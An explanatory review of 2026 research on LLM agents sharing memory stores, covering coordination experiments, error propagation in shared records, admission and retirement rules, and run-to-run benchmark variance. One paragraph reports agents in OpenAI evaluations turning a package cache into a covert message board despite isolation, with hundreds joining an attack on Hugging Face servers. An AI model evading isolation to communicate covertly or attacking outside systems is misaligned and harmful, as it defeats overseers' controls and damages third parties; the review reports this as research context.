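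Two of the models also attempted every task on their own, using the version with similarity search. On ALFWorld, GPT-OSS 20B rose from 25.2% to 40.1% and Qwen3-32B from 38.0% to 54.7%. On WebArena, GPT-OSS went from 12 tasks to 20 and Qwen from 15 to 16. The store reduced tokens per solved task by 11–34%, but that count seems to leave out the calls that decide when to search.

Success on ALFWorld rose steadily as the experimenters increased the store from 10% to 100% of its full size. On WebArena, success dipped at half size and was highest at full size.

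### Whether one model's records help another

On ALFWorld they clearly do. Most of the 34 models had each written no more than 0.1% of the store, so nearly everything they read came from another agent. But 78% of the store came from a single small network that the benchmark's developers had trained on ALFWorld, so part of the gain may come from copying a specialist. That network supplied only 35% of the retrieved excerpts, however, while 31 models that had together written only 1.4% of the store supplied 32%.

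It is less clear which models benefit from which. The experimenters compared each model's success when it read a particular producer's excerpts with its success without a store. On ALFWorld, success rose in 51% of these pairs of reader and producer with similarity search, and in 61% with the best learned ranking. Stronger producers were not reliably more helpful than weaker ones. The experimenters conclude that the benefits are spread across the population, but each model attempted only about 40 ALFWorld tasks over the five runs, too few to say much about individual pairs. Agents may also search more often on difficult tasks, which would make the producers they read look less helpful.

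Much of what carried over was probably general. When the search could return only excerpts from other types of household task, agents succeeded on 59.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 64.6% with an unrestricted search and 47.1% without a store. Excerpts from other types of task therefore gave about three-quarters of the gain. Agents may have learned from them how to look for objects or word their commands, which is useful in any household task. On 47 WebArena tasks, agents completed 14 with an unrestricted search and only 9 with excerpts from other types of task. The experimenters don't give a no-store score for those 47 tasks, so the excerpts may not have helped.

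In a final test, the experimenters added records of the test tasks themselves, in the same setting. They ran it once, with GPT-OSS 20B.

| Store | ALFWorld success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1% | 16.6% |
| Records of other tasks only | 34.3% | 20.0% |
| Records of the same tasks included | 38.7% | 40.4% |

On ALFWorld, records of other tasks gave most of the benefit. On WebArena, they added 3.4 points, and including records of the same tasks added another 20.4. Teams that work through a benchmark several times, as Synergy's agents did, store records of the same tasks they will face again, so on tasks like WebArena's their gains could be several times larger than on new tasks.

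## Whether agents use a shared store without being told to

MATM saves agents' records and searches them automatically, so its agents never have to decide to share anything. CORAL leaves more to the agents but uses timed prompts to remind them to write. When agents get less help than this, a store is useful only if one agent writes down what another needs and the second agent checks the store after the entry is written.

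### Two halves of one problem

In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave groups of four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared store, without telling them that other agents existed. Two agents in each group held halves of the same problem, and the other two had problems they could solve alone. In one trial, agent 0 had to add the digits of 861298 (34) and agent 2 had to add the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither could see the other's number.

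The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace, where it could save intermediate results, and told the agent to "check your workspace again before submitting". At each step, the agent could list the entries' names, read an entry, write one or submit its answer.

In this trial, which used GPT-6 Astra, all four agents first listed the store and found it empty. Agents 0 and 2 saved their sums as `C_B` and `C_A`, the names given in their tasks. They then listed the store again, read each other's entries and submitted 1,326.

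The table gives results for nine models, leaving out trials that ended in technical errors or unreadable replies. The last column comes from a second implementation of the experiment.

| Model | One of the pair wrote an entry | An agent read another's entry | Both of the pair answered correctly | Both correct, second implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
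| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | too few valid trials |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 of 49 | 45 of 49 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 34 of 49 | 26 of 49 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 96 | 6 of 96 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
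| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |

The models differed mainly in whether they wrote anything, and larger models were not more likely to write. Agents that saw someone else's entry in a listing almost always went on to read it, doing so in 493 of 501 trials across both implementations. When the experimenters put both halves in the store before the start, all four models they tested used them. Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had written nothing in its earlier 100 trials, then got both answers right in all 50 trials.

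### Looking once, while the store is empty

Abrahamsson and colleagues then varied whether the agents really shared the store and whether the instructions included the reminder to check it again. In the private version, each agent saw only its own entries but received the same instructions as in the shared version. The table gives the number of trials out of 50 for GPT-6 Astra, with the first implementation before the slash and the second after it.

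| Store and instructions | One of the pair wrote | An agent read another's entry | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, with reminder | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Shared, no reminder | 28 / 23 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Private, with reminder | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Private, no reminder | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

No pair achieved joint success when the store was private. This was almost certain, since neither agent could work out the other's half, but it confirms that the agents had no other route to the answer. Agents wrote to the private store just as often, so they were probably keeping notes for themselves. In the main trials of the first implementation, 381 agents from the pairs read another agent's entry, but only 21 of them, none running on GPT-6 Astra, mentioned any other party in their reasoning.

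The reminder had a large effect on whether agents looked in the store again. Every agent in a pair looked at its first step, when the store was empty, and the partner's first entry typically appeared one step later. With the reminder, 99 of 100 Astra agents in the first implementation looked again after the partner had written. Without the reminder, none of the 100 agents did. For 71 of them, the partner never wrote anything. Another 16 had submitted an answer before the partner wrote, and the remaining 13 kept working without looking again.

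The reminder made Astra agents write more and check the store again. With GPT-5.4 mini, removing it cut the number of trials in which one agent read another's entry from 33 of 50 to 11, but left writing unchanged. The second implementation did not show this effect. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely wrote with or without the reminder, so its agents had little to find in the store.

### What the second implementation changed

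A second researcher in the same group rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without access to the original system. Most of the pattern recurred with the original instructions, but Astra pairs succeeded in only 13 of 50 trials when the researcher used their own wording. Those agents also ran at a lower reasoning setting, so the wording may not be the cause.

Small technical choices also affected the results. In the trials with the new wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 often wrote a sentence before its command. The program rejected these replies, which invalidated all 50 of the model's trials. GPT-5.4 mini often sent several commands at once when the researcher reached it through a different service, and the program removed those agents as well. In one condition, about half of the rejected replies began with a command to write, so the program removed agents that were about to share something.

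The tasks also made sharing easier than it would be in most real work, because their text named the missing value. An agent knew what to look for, and its partner had an obvious name to store it under. In the first implementation, nearly two-thirds of cross-agent reads used a name from the task text.

### A message board with no instruction to use it

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could work alone but could benefit from sharing. Five copies of one model each had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test each function at only eight points. The copies did not know that they all had the same functions. Pooling their results could give them up to 40 points per function.

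The instructions told each agent to maximize its own score. In one condition, the instructions also said that a shared message board was available, but did not ask the agent to use it. An agent that always guesses a function's average value scores about 0.5, and one that predicts perfectly scores 1. The table shows averages over ten runs for seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Score without the board | Messages per run with the board | Change in score with the board |
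|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.629 | 28.5 | +0.315 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.652 | 27.7 | +0.113 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.679 | 35.4 | +0.104 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.582 | 7.1 | +0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.617 | 4.8 | +0.012 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.577 | 0 | +0.001 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.504 | 0 | +0.010 |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 posted nothing either. Every agent had the same number of test points with and without the board, so extra attempts can't explain the three large gains.

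Posting did not help when no other agent read the posts. In most runs, Fable agents checked the board before anything had been posted, as the Astra agents without a reminder did, then solved the problem alone and posted a summary at the end. Only 4% of the Fable agents read a message from another agent.

Argon agents shared early enough to affect one another's work. In one run, an agent asked the others to hold their queries, and they waited for its first results before choosing which points to test. In an Astra run on the same functions, the agents did not share results until they had used seven of their eight points. The earlier sharing may explain why Argon gained more, although the comparison rests on a few runs that Eichhorn and colleagues inspected by hand.

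Agents also shared more when they found that others' results were relevant. With 16 points per function, Sol agents posted three or four messages per run before first reading one from another agent, whether or not they had functions in common. After that, they posted 31.8 messages if they had all their functions in common and 7.7 if they had none.

Eichhorn and colleagues compare these patterns with human social learning, in which people rely more on others when learning alone is difficult. The patterns only partly match this theory. Gains largely disappeared at 32 points per function, as it predicts, but Sol and Astra posted less with four points than with eight or 16. With four points, each agent needed more help but had less information to share.

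A further test replaced the board with a folder the agents weren't told about, which contained a fictitious agent's request for data. Sol and Astra agents wrote messages in every run with four or eight points. Luna agents never replied, though 149 of 150 saw the request. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate.

Agents elsewhere have set up a channel on their own. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI evaluations turned a software package cache into a message board, although the evaluations were supposed to keep them apart. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets.

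### Athanor: four agents and a late notice

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, studied a team on a much longer task. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, spent 104 hours post-training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small public model, to raise its average score on six tasks. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into one that follows instructions and solves problems. From the start, each agent could read the others' files and fetch their checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights).

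In the first 15.8 hours, the agents read one another's files 37 times but wrote no notes for teammates and fetched no checkpoints. The operator then told them that the final result would count the team's submission, which their original instructions had not mentioned. An agent fetched a teammate's checkpoint 56 seconds later, and within minutes all four had written their first notes. By the end, they had written 160 versions of these notes and fetched 57 checkpoints.

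One method that spread was a fix for endless repetition. Agent 3 found that its model often repeated itself endlessly when it always chose the most likely next word, as most of the tests required. Reinforcement learning did not help, because the practice answers were generated with some randomness and rarely fell into loops. Agent 3 then generated a quarter of them without randomness so that the training would penalize loops. With this change and a new set of practice problems, the model's score rose from 49.7 to 57.3. All four agents were using the method within six hours of its first use.

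From hour 21, every new best checkpoint combined work by several agents, often by averaging their models' weights. The table compares the team's submission with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the developer's instruction-following version of the model. The agents did not know the held-out tasks existed.

| Measurement | Starting model | Team's submission | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six development tasks, limits used during the run | 16.1 | 66.1 | 66.4 |
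| Six held-out tasks, limits used during the run | 8.7 | 46.7 | 48.0 |
| Six development tasks, longer answers allowed | 15.9 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Six held-out tasks, longer answers allowed | 9.2 | 48.2 | 47.9 |

The differences between the last two columns are within the margin of error, so the team roughly matched the developer's version.

Given the timing, the notice almost certainly prompted the first exchanges, but sharing might have started soon anyway. The agents' first full training runs took 4.4 to 8.5 hours, and two of the checkpoints they fetched when the notice arrived dated from hours 14.1 and 15.5. Few good checkpoints were available before then. The notice may have worked by reminding the agents of their teammates rather than by changing their goal. A message that mentioned only the shared files would have helped to separate these explanations.

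It is also unknown how much sharing raised the final score. Of the models the submission was built from, the best one trained by a single agent scored 61.7. The submission scored 66.1, but the later models had also received more training. Zhou and colleagues ran one campaign, which cost about $12,000, and acknowledge that they neither repeated it nor ran one without sharing. The four agents' final models are not independent repeats, because each was built partly from the others' work.

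Still, Athanor shows that a model that shares nothing in one setting may be able to share in another. Claude Opus 5.5 posted nothing in Eichhorn and colleagues' experiment, where each agent had its own score to maximize and ran at a low reasoning setting.

### Instructions, incentives and reminders

Agents told to pursue a common goal do not always share information. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told groups of ten agents to maximize their total revenue. Each agent needed information that others held, and sending it cost nothing. Groups running OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as full cooperation would allow. When a program answered every request on the agents' behalf, the groups reached 95%, so the main problem was that agents withheld information.

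Instructions that spelled out when to request, send and submit raised o3's output by 83%, and a small bonus for each piece of information sent raised it by 191%. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half the maximum output. The instructions raised GPT-5 mini's output by 99%, and the bonus raised it by 75%. Neither changed the output of Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro by more than 6%. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

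A reminder can make an agent check the store again, but checking doesn't help if no one has written anything there. Software could make checking unnecessary by showing agents new entries as they arrive. Nearly every model in Abrahamsson and colleagues' trials used an entry once it was visible, so getting agents to write may be harder than getting them to read.

Detailed instructions can work well when agents can tell which results are good. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) told agents to choose different approaches, log their findings and adopt another agent's approach only if its results were clearly better. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, teams of five Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents completed 8.0% of games. The best of five separate agents completed 2.2%, and it took 33 separate agents to match the team. The five-agent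 comparison controls for the number of attempts, but the team generated about twice as much text.

The advantage depended on budget and feedback. In two games, teams of five agents did worse than a single agent when they had to split one agent's usual number of moves. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, two agents that shared did no better than two separate attempts. Park and colleagues attribute this to feedback that does not reliably show which of two partial solutions is better. Instructions can get agents to post their findings, but the agents still need some way to tell which findings to build on.

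## False and outdated records in a shared store

An agent that builds on a wrong finding may also record what it did, so the next agent finds two entries that seem to agree. A mistake can spread this way without an attacker, even if every agent reports honestly. In a survey of 435 works, Ding and colleagues found that research has focused more on collecting and retrieving records than on repairing or removing them. Several papers from 2026 measure the damage uncorrected records do and what it takes to prevent it.

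### One false entry and three readers

The invented export program, which cuts tables off at 10,000 rows unless `row_cap` is 0, shows how the process can start. The store already has a correct note about the setting. Agent D sets `row_cap` to 0 to export a table of 12,000 suppliers, and the program crashes because the disk is full. D blames the setting and writes a note advising others to leave `row_cap` alone for supplier tables.

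Agents E, F and G each have a large supplier table to export. They read D's note, leave the setting alone, get a file with no error message and record that the advice worked. All three files are missing every row after the 10,000th. The store now has four entries in favour of leaving the setting alone and one against.

Suppose D's claim was as likely to be true as false before anyone reported on it, and that an agent who tests such a claim reports correctly 80% of the time. One report in favour makes the claim 80% likely. Four independent reports in favour would make its probability

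$$\frac{0.8^4}{0.8^4 + 0.2^4} \approx 99.6\%.$$

E, F and G never tried the setting that D warned against, so their notes add no evidence and the figure should stay at 80%. An agent that counts each note as separate evidence would be far too confident in a false claim.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) separates two steps in this process. In error propagation, an existing error changes what an agent does, as when E exports an incomplete file. In error reproduction, an agent records the effect of that error in a new lesson, as when E writes its own note.

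A false record often starts with an agent's wrong explanation of its own failure. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) gives the example of a task that forbids paying for a reservation change with travel certificates. An agent tries to pay with one, and the system rejects the payment. The agent may then blame the order of its steps and store advice to retry the forbidden payment with the steps reordered. The paper calls this a self-confirmation trap.

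*Honest Lying* (2026) found similar errors in Reflexion, the early system whose agents reread their own diagnoses of past failures. In 16 household tasks where the agent was stuck, none of its 121 diagnoses named the object it needed. The agent could solve some of the tasks once the experimenters removed the memory. These tasks were selected because the agent was stuck, so they show how diagnoses go wrong but not how often.

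### False beliefs on a simulated island

Notes can contain useful discoveries and harmful mistakes at the same time. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island with blocks, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms. The agents had no assigned goal. Every hour, the island and each agent's context were reset, but the agents kept their notes. After 30 hours, these agents and 13 agents with no notes each got four new goals, with one hour for each goal.

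| Goal | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents with no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores, but two agents reached only four blocks | Similar scores, and every agent reached at least five |

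The notes helped with the first three goals. On the fourth, two agents with notes did worse than every agent without them. Cloos and colleagues looked for a cause in the notes of Agent 7, one of the weakest tower builders. Agent 7 had wrongly recorded that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the experimenters erased every mention of this belief and ran the agent five more times, its towers were significantly taller.

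The same test showed that correct notes can matter just as much. Agent 2 had discovered that throwing the rock hard creates extra blocks. Without its notes on this, it built an average of two towers instead of six, and its scores on the other goals did not change. Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing, which sends a block much higher. Erasing its note on this raised its time to land a block on the highest point from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. But without the note, it put more objects there when it was free to climb, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them. A true note can therefore hurt performance if it leads an agent to stop using a better method.

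These erasures are strong evidence about the three agents tested, because nothing else about the agents changed. They don't show how common harmful beliefs are, since the experimenters chose which agents and beliefs to test.

Some false beliefs did not last. One agent had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but it later tried again from a higher position, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the highest point. However, agents rarely deleted notes, and an agent that holds a belief like Agent 7's is less likely to run the test that would disprove it.

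Each agent had its own notes, and different agents made different mistakes. Cloos and colleagues therefore suggest that sharing discoveries could help, but they did not test this. Sharing would probably work best if agents explored on their own first, because an agent that started by reading Agent 7's advice might never try placing blocks.

### How a store became 99% false

*Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied the simplest form of the cycle of reading and rewriting. The store started with ten records about one invented fact, such as a company's revenue. In the main test, nine of them gave the same wrong figure, which differed from the true one by a single digit. At each of 150 steps, the agent read eight records drawn at random, answered a question about the fact and added its answer to the store. The prompt gave no hint that any record might be wrong.

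The store kept every record, including the one true record, so the false share could reach at most 159/160, or 99.4%, if every new answer was false. Many runs finished at or near that limit, and most of the others ended with mostly true records. Across five small and mid-sized models with 44 runs each, 173 of the 220 runs ended with a majority of false records. Only eight runs finished with a false share between about 31% and 51%.

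Two runs with the model Gemma 3 27B diverged at the first answer, although in both the agent's first draw contained seven false records and the true one. One agent answered correctly and went on to give the true figure in 148 of its 150 answers, which reduced the false share of its store to 6.9%. The other gave the false figure first and never gave the true one, so the false share of its store ended at the 99.4% limit.

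Chen and colleagues describe the average change with one function. Let f be the false share of the store, n the number of records, and γ(f) the average chance that the agent's next answer is false. Then each new answer changes the false share by about

$$\frac{\gamma(f) - f}{n}.$$

If the agent repeats falsehoods less often than they occur in the store, the share of false records should slowly fall. Four of the five models met this condition at the start, yet false records still came to dominate the store in most of their runs. The equation behind this prediction describes an average, and a few unlucky answers have a large effect while the store is small. Chen and colleagues say they cannot fully explain the split between the two outcomes. The split does depend on agents copying more when they see more false records. A simulated reader that ignored the store and answered at random often ended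 between the two outcomes.

Larger models did no better. In a smaller test with frontier models, false records took over in 85% of runs, including all 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Several conditions affected whether a store recovered:

- **Early corrections.** True entries from outside helped most when they came first. A true entry multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1), which removes about 9% of it when the store has ten records but less than 1% when it has 150.
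- **Prior knowledge.** In a version with real capital cities, models were less likely to repeat a false record about a fact they already knew. When all eight records were false, the chance was 71% for the third of facts they knew least well and 41% for the third they knew best.
- **The search method.** Ranking records by similarity, as most real systems do, kept returning the same eight. When one record in ten was false at the start, this cut the takeover rate from 53% to 3%. When nine in ten were false, it raised the rate from about 90% to 100%.

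The next table shows how often false records took over when some of the 150 new entries were true ones from outside. Each figure covers 15 runs. With no outside entries, false records took over in 47% of runs.

| True entries from outside | All at the start | Spread evenly | All at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15 | 20% | 33% | 40% |
| 45 | 7% | 20% | 47% |

The individual rates are unreliable. With no outside entries, the rate was 47% in 15 runs but 79% in the main test of 220. But early corrections again worked better than late ones in a repeat with 220 runs for each timing.

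Two common safeguards failed when most entries in the store were false at the start. A gate that admitted only answers that agreed with the majority raised the share of false entries to 99.3% with every model, because it rejected corrections. Labels showing where each entry came from did not reduce takeovers, because an entry's origin did not indicate whether it was true.

In stores where 90% of the records were false, four models answered correctly 18% of the time from a single draw of records. When they tried eight separate draws, at least one draw led to the right answer for 69% of the items. A reader with some way to check answers could therefore have recovered many of the facts, even from a badly contaminated store.

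This is a harsh test, because the agent could not check anything and stored every answer it gave. On most real tasks, a wrong belief eventually causes a visible failure, and a verifier like EinsteinArena's would catch the error at once. The experiment also used one agent rather than a team, but that probably matters less, because the model's answers depended on the records it had just read, which any agent could have written.

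### Rules for accepting entries

A team can try to stop false claims before they enter the store. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for doing this. Six agents worked for six rounds on invented topics. They read the shared store and a set of documents, some of them false, and proposed claims to add to the store. After the last round, a separate agent answered a question using only the store. The experimenters ran 100 setups with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

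When the store held one unsupported false claim and no true one, the answering agent repeated the false claim in 97–99% of cases, depending on the model. The agent had no other source, so its only alternative was to decline to answer, which it did whenever a rule had kept every entry out of the store.

A competing true entry made the agent much less likely to give a false answer. With one true and one false claim in the store, the agent gave only the false answer in 15% of 160 cases and named both in another 29%. Qwen mentioned the false value in 60% of its answers in these cases, and Claude in 16%. With one true claim and three or more false ones, the agent gave only the false answer in 42% of cases, but there were only 24 such cases. All the cases with a competing true entry came from scenarios in which an authoritative document later confirmed it, so an unconfirmed true entry might help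 less.

The table compares the rules. Each range covers the four models, and the last column counts only setups with a true answer to find.

| Rule for accepting a claim | False answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Accept if a cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Let a language model decide | 19–45% | 40–78% |
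| Require two sources that don't look like copies | 11–18% | 17% |
| Require a recent official source and no contradiction | 6–9% | 58–65% |

One way to address the problem of E, F and G repeating D is to require two separate sources, but this rule kept out nearly everything, including 87–95% of the true claims. It blocked word-for-word copies but usually accepted a reworded copy as a second source. Li and colleagues also tested a version given exact information about which documents were copies of which. That version blocked reworded copies too, but it accepted false claims from two independent sources about as often as true ones.

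The official-source rule gave the best balance, but it relied entirely on labels. When the experimenters labeled a reworded false copy as an official register document, the share of false answers in those setups rose from 0 to 70%. The rule also gave no correct answers when the true information came from ordinary sources. It would suit a company with well-kept official documents better than a team exploring something new, where no official source exists yet.

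Two published tools did little to reduce false claims on their own. Mem0, a memory system that merges similar entries, removed repetition, but about as many stores contained a false claim as without it. A-MemGuard, which checks claims against their sources and nearby entries, rejected at most 18% of false claims because they usually matched a source.

This experiment provides only limited evidence about self-confirming errors, because reading the store led agents to agree with existing false entries but to add almost no new ones over six rounds. Li and colleagues checked this by letting agents write to the store without reading it. With Claude, the number of claims per setup fell from 8.3 to 2.2, so most of what the agents had been writing followed from what they had read. But the number of false entries across 60 setups fell only from 28 to 27, and with Qwen it did not change. The rule in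 this test accepted every claim, so agreement could not help a claim get in. Li and colleagues have not tested whether agreement would help under a rule that counts support.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* proposes a stricter process, in which a third party writes the lesson and every reviewer must approve it before it enters the store. This separates the agent that made a mistake from the one that explains it. However, the process needs more model calls, and reviewers who read the same false source could still all approve a false lesson.

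### Facts that used to be true

Acceptance rules can't catch a fact that was true when an agent recorded it but has since become false. After software changes, a note about the old version can still look like the best match for a new task. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a series of tasks that each needed the right tool. Partway through, the right tool changed without notice. The table shows success rates after the change, averaged over 50 runs.

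| Memory rule | Success after the change |
|---|---|
| No memory | 30.9% |
| Add entries and never remove them | 21.0% |
| Replace an old entry when a newer method succeeds | 21.0% |
| Clear the memory after failures | 79.6% |
| Retire entries that stop working (TEPA) | 95.0% |

The store that only added entries did worse than no memory because the old advice kept leading the program to choose the wrong tool. Replacing entries after a success did not help either, because a program that follows the old advice keeps failing and never gets the success that would replace the entry.

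TEPA counts how often each entry has worked (s) and failed (f), and estimates its reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). It retires an entry when the estimate falls below 0.3 after at least five results. On that test alone, an entry that had worked ten times would survive 24 failures in a row. TEPA therefore also retires an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, based on at least three results. Retired entries go into an archive, so an agent or a person can restore them if the old conditions return.

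These results show how the rules behave but are weaker evidence about language models, because a fixed program chose the tools. A model might notice repeated failures and try something else. On a test where a language model answered questions and the new fact was stated outright, simple replacement and TEPA both scored 89.0%, compared with 58.3% for keeping everything.

In another test, user preferences changed. The add-only store succeeded in 13.8% of cases after the change, compared with 83.7% for no memory and 87.2% for TEPA with an extra check on new entries. Over the whole test, though, that version of TEPA did no better than having no memory.

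TEPA also has to identify which entries are about the same thing, which is easy for a named setting or a user's address but hard for a general lesson about debugging. On questions that required combining several facts, its score fell to 4.0%.

Editing a store as new facts arrive can also delete facts that are still valid. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model reviews the entries closest to each new fact and decides whether to keep, rewrite or delete them. Outdated answers fell to 1.3%, but for 13.3% of the facts, no version appeared in the search results any longer, because the model had deleted facts about other subjects that the new facts did not affect.

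*MoM* (2026) found that overwriting could also leave more outdated answers than keeping every version. With Mem0, the rate of outdated answers rose from 43.8% to 59.2% as the history grew about fortyfold. Some answers were outdated because Mem0 often failed to update at all, and the paper notes that its developers built it for conversations rather than long lists of changing facts. When an update goes wrong, nothing in the store distinguishes the old value from the new one. An archive like TEPA's avoids permanent loss but needs more storage and a reliable way to mark which version is current.

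### Filtering by success

Another remedy is to store only records of successful work. This would not have helped in the export example, because E, F and G all thought their exports had worked. Filtering also reduces the experience available, as *Learning from Others, Acting for You* shows.

In one of its tests, agents serving 20 simulated users started with empty stores and worked through 252 tasks on real websites. A record could enter the store only if a minimum share of its steps was correct. The last two columns give the average share of correct steps for agents that shared experience and for agents that kept only local stores.

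| Minimum share of correct steps | Records accepted, with sharing | Websites covered, with sharing | Score with sharing | Score with local stores only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 58 | 37.9% | 37.3% |
| 67% | 88 | 41 | 38.3% | 37.1% |
| 75% | 80 | 36 | 38.9% | 37.1% |
| 90% | 43 | 23 | 39.0% | 36.2% |
| 99.9% | 34 | 15 | 37.8% | 34.7% |

With local stores, the strictest filter cut the number of websites covered from 57 to 7, and the score fell by 2.6 points, to below the 36.9% that the same model scored without memory in a separate test. The few entries left were mostly about other websites, and irrelevant entries can lower scores. The drop was smaller with sharing, because an agent could still use another user's record of the site it was working on. A fairly strict filter gave the best results with sharing, but scores across the filters differed by only 1.2 points over three runs,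 so the exact best setting is uncertain.

The quality of the records mattered more than the filter did. In a test with a fixed number of training tasks, *Learning from Others, Acting for You* replaced human demonstrations with the agents' own attempts, including failed ones. The score with sharing fell from 46.6% to 40.7%, while the score with local stores fell from 41.9% to 40.4%. This reduced the gain from sharing from 4.7 points to 0.3.

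The filter also had the advantage of measuring each step against a human demonstration of the same task, which real teams often lack. A team without one has to rely on a verifier or on the agents' own judgement, and relying on the agents lets in errors they don't notice.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* suggests that agents keep the raw records, write lessons for the task at hand and discard the lessons afterwards. This avoids having to choose which stored lessons to trust. A wrong lesson can still affect the task it was written for, and its influence may remain in the record of that task, but the next lesson isn't written from it. In the export example, a reader of the raw records would see that three supplier tables all came out at exactly 10,000 rows, a clue missing from the notes. However, every agent has to find the relevant records and work out the lessons again.

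## Benchmarks that follow agents across sessions, and what a single run misses

Archiving retired entries or rewriting lessons for each task helps only over many sessions, and most agent benchmarks cover just one. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven agents could write software documentation that experienced technical writers would accept. Each agent worked on each of 292 items once, in a fresh container with no trace of earlier work.

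In this design, every item starts with no saved experience, so even repeated runs can't show learning between sessions. Each agent also ran only once per item. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore describe "one sampled trajectory per agent and item" and do not measure how reliably an agent would make the same decision or reach the same quality again. The top two agents scored 47.3 and 46.2 out of 100, and another run could easily reverse their order.

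The fresh containers stop agents from copying one another's work, as a benchmark of individual skill must. In an earlier version of the benchmark, the agents shared a host, and 6% of runs copied directly from other agents' records. A test of a shared store has to let agents read one another's work but hide any answers to the item they are working on.

### Two teams that tie in the first session

Suppose two teams, A and B, each get 100 new tasks per session, all equally hard, with one try at each. Only Team B's notes are useful. The table gives the expected number of tasks each team solves.

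| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Team B | 50 | 55 | 60 | 64 | 68 |

The two teams tie in a single-run evaluation, which covers only the first session. Both have the same $P_{\text{reset}}$, and Team B's gap over its own baseline grows from 0 to 18 points only in the later sessions. Real scores would be noisier. Chance typically shifts the difference between two such scores by about 7 points, so it could easily explain a 5-point lead in session 2, but an 18-point lead in session 5 would probably be real.

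Even then, Team B may have been lucky in another way, because its agents read notes from earlier sessions. A lucky discovery or a false note in session 1 can raise or lower every later score, so Team B's 500 attempts are not independent. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, runs that began almost identically could end with stores that were mostly true or almost entirely false. In a benchmark without a store, tasks don't affect one another, so a single run gives some idea of chance variation. A test of a store needs several complete runs, each starting with an empty store.

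### How much scores vary by chance

Scores vary from run to run even without a memory store. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 combinations of model, agent program and sampling setting ten times each on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. Within each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature 0, a setting that in theory makes a model's output repeatable. They warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be noise.

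A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs that a comparison needs. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two systems. To detect that difference about 80% of the time, each system needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is typical of these data, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine runs of each system. A 5-point gain takes two or three.

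The same data provide a rough no-store comparison for Synergy, which worked through this benchmark repeatedly with a store. Without a store, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the bugs per try on average and 76.2% at least once in five tries. Synergy started from a similar level and had reached about 77% or higher by its fifth pass. Synergy used a different model, but the similar figures suggest that saving and reusing lucky fixes could explain much of its early gain.

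According to *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), 42% of the combinations of agent setup and task finished in some runs but not in others. The share ranged from 18% to 72% across four tasks.

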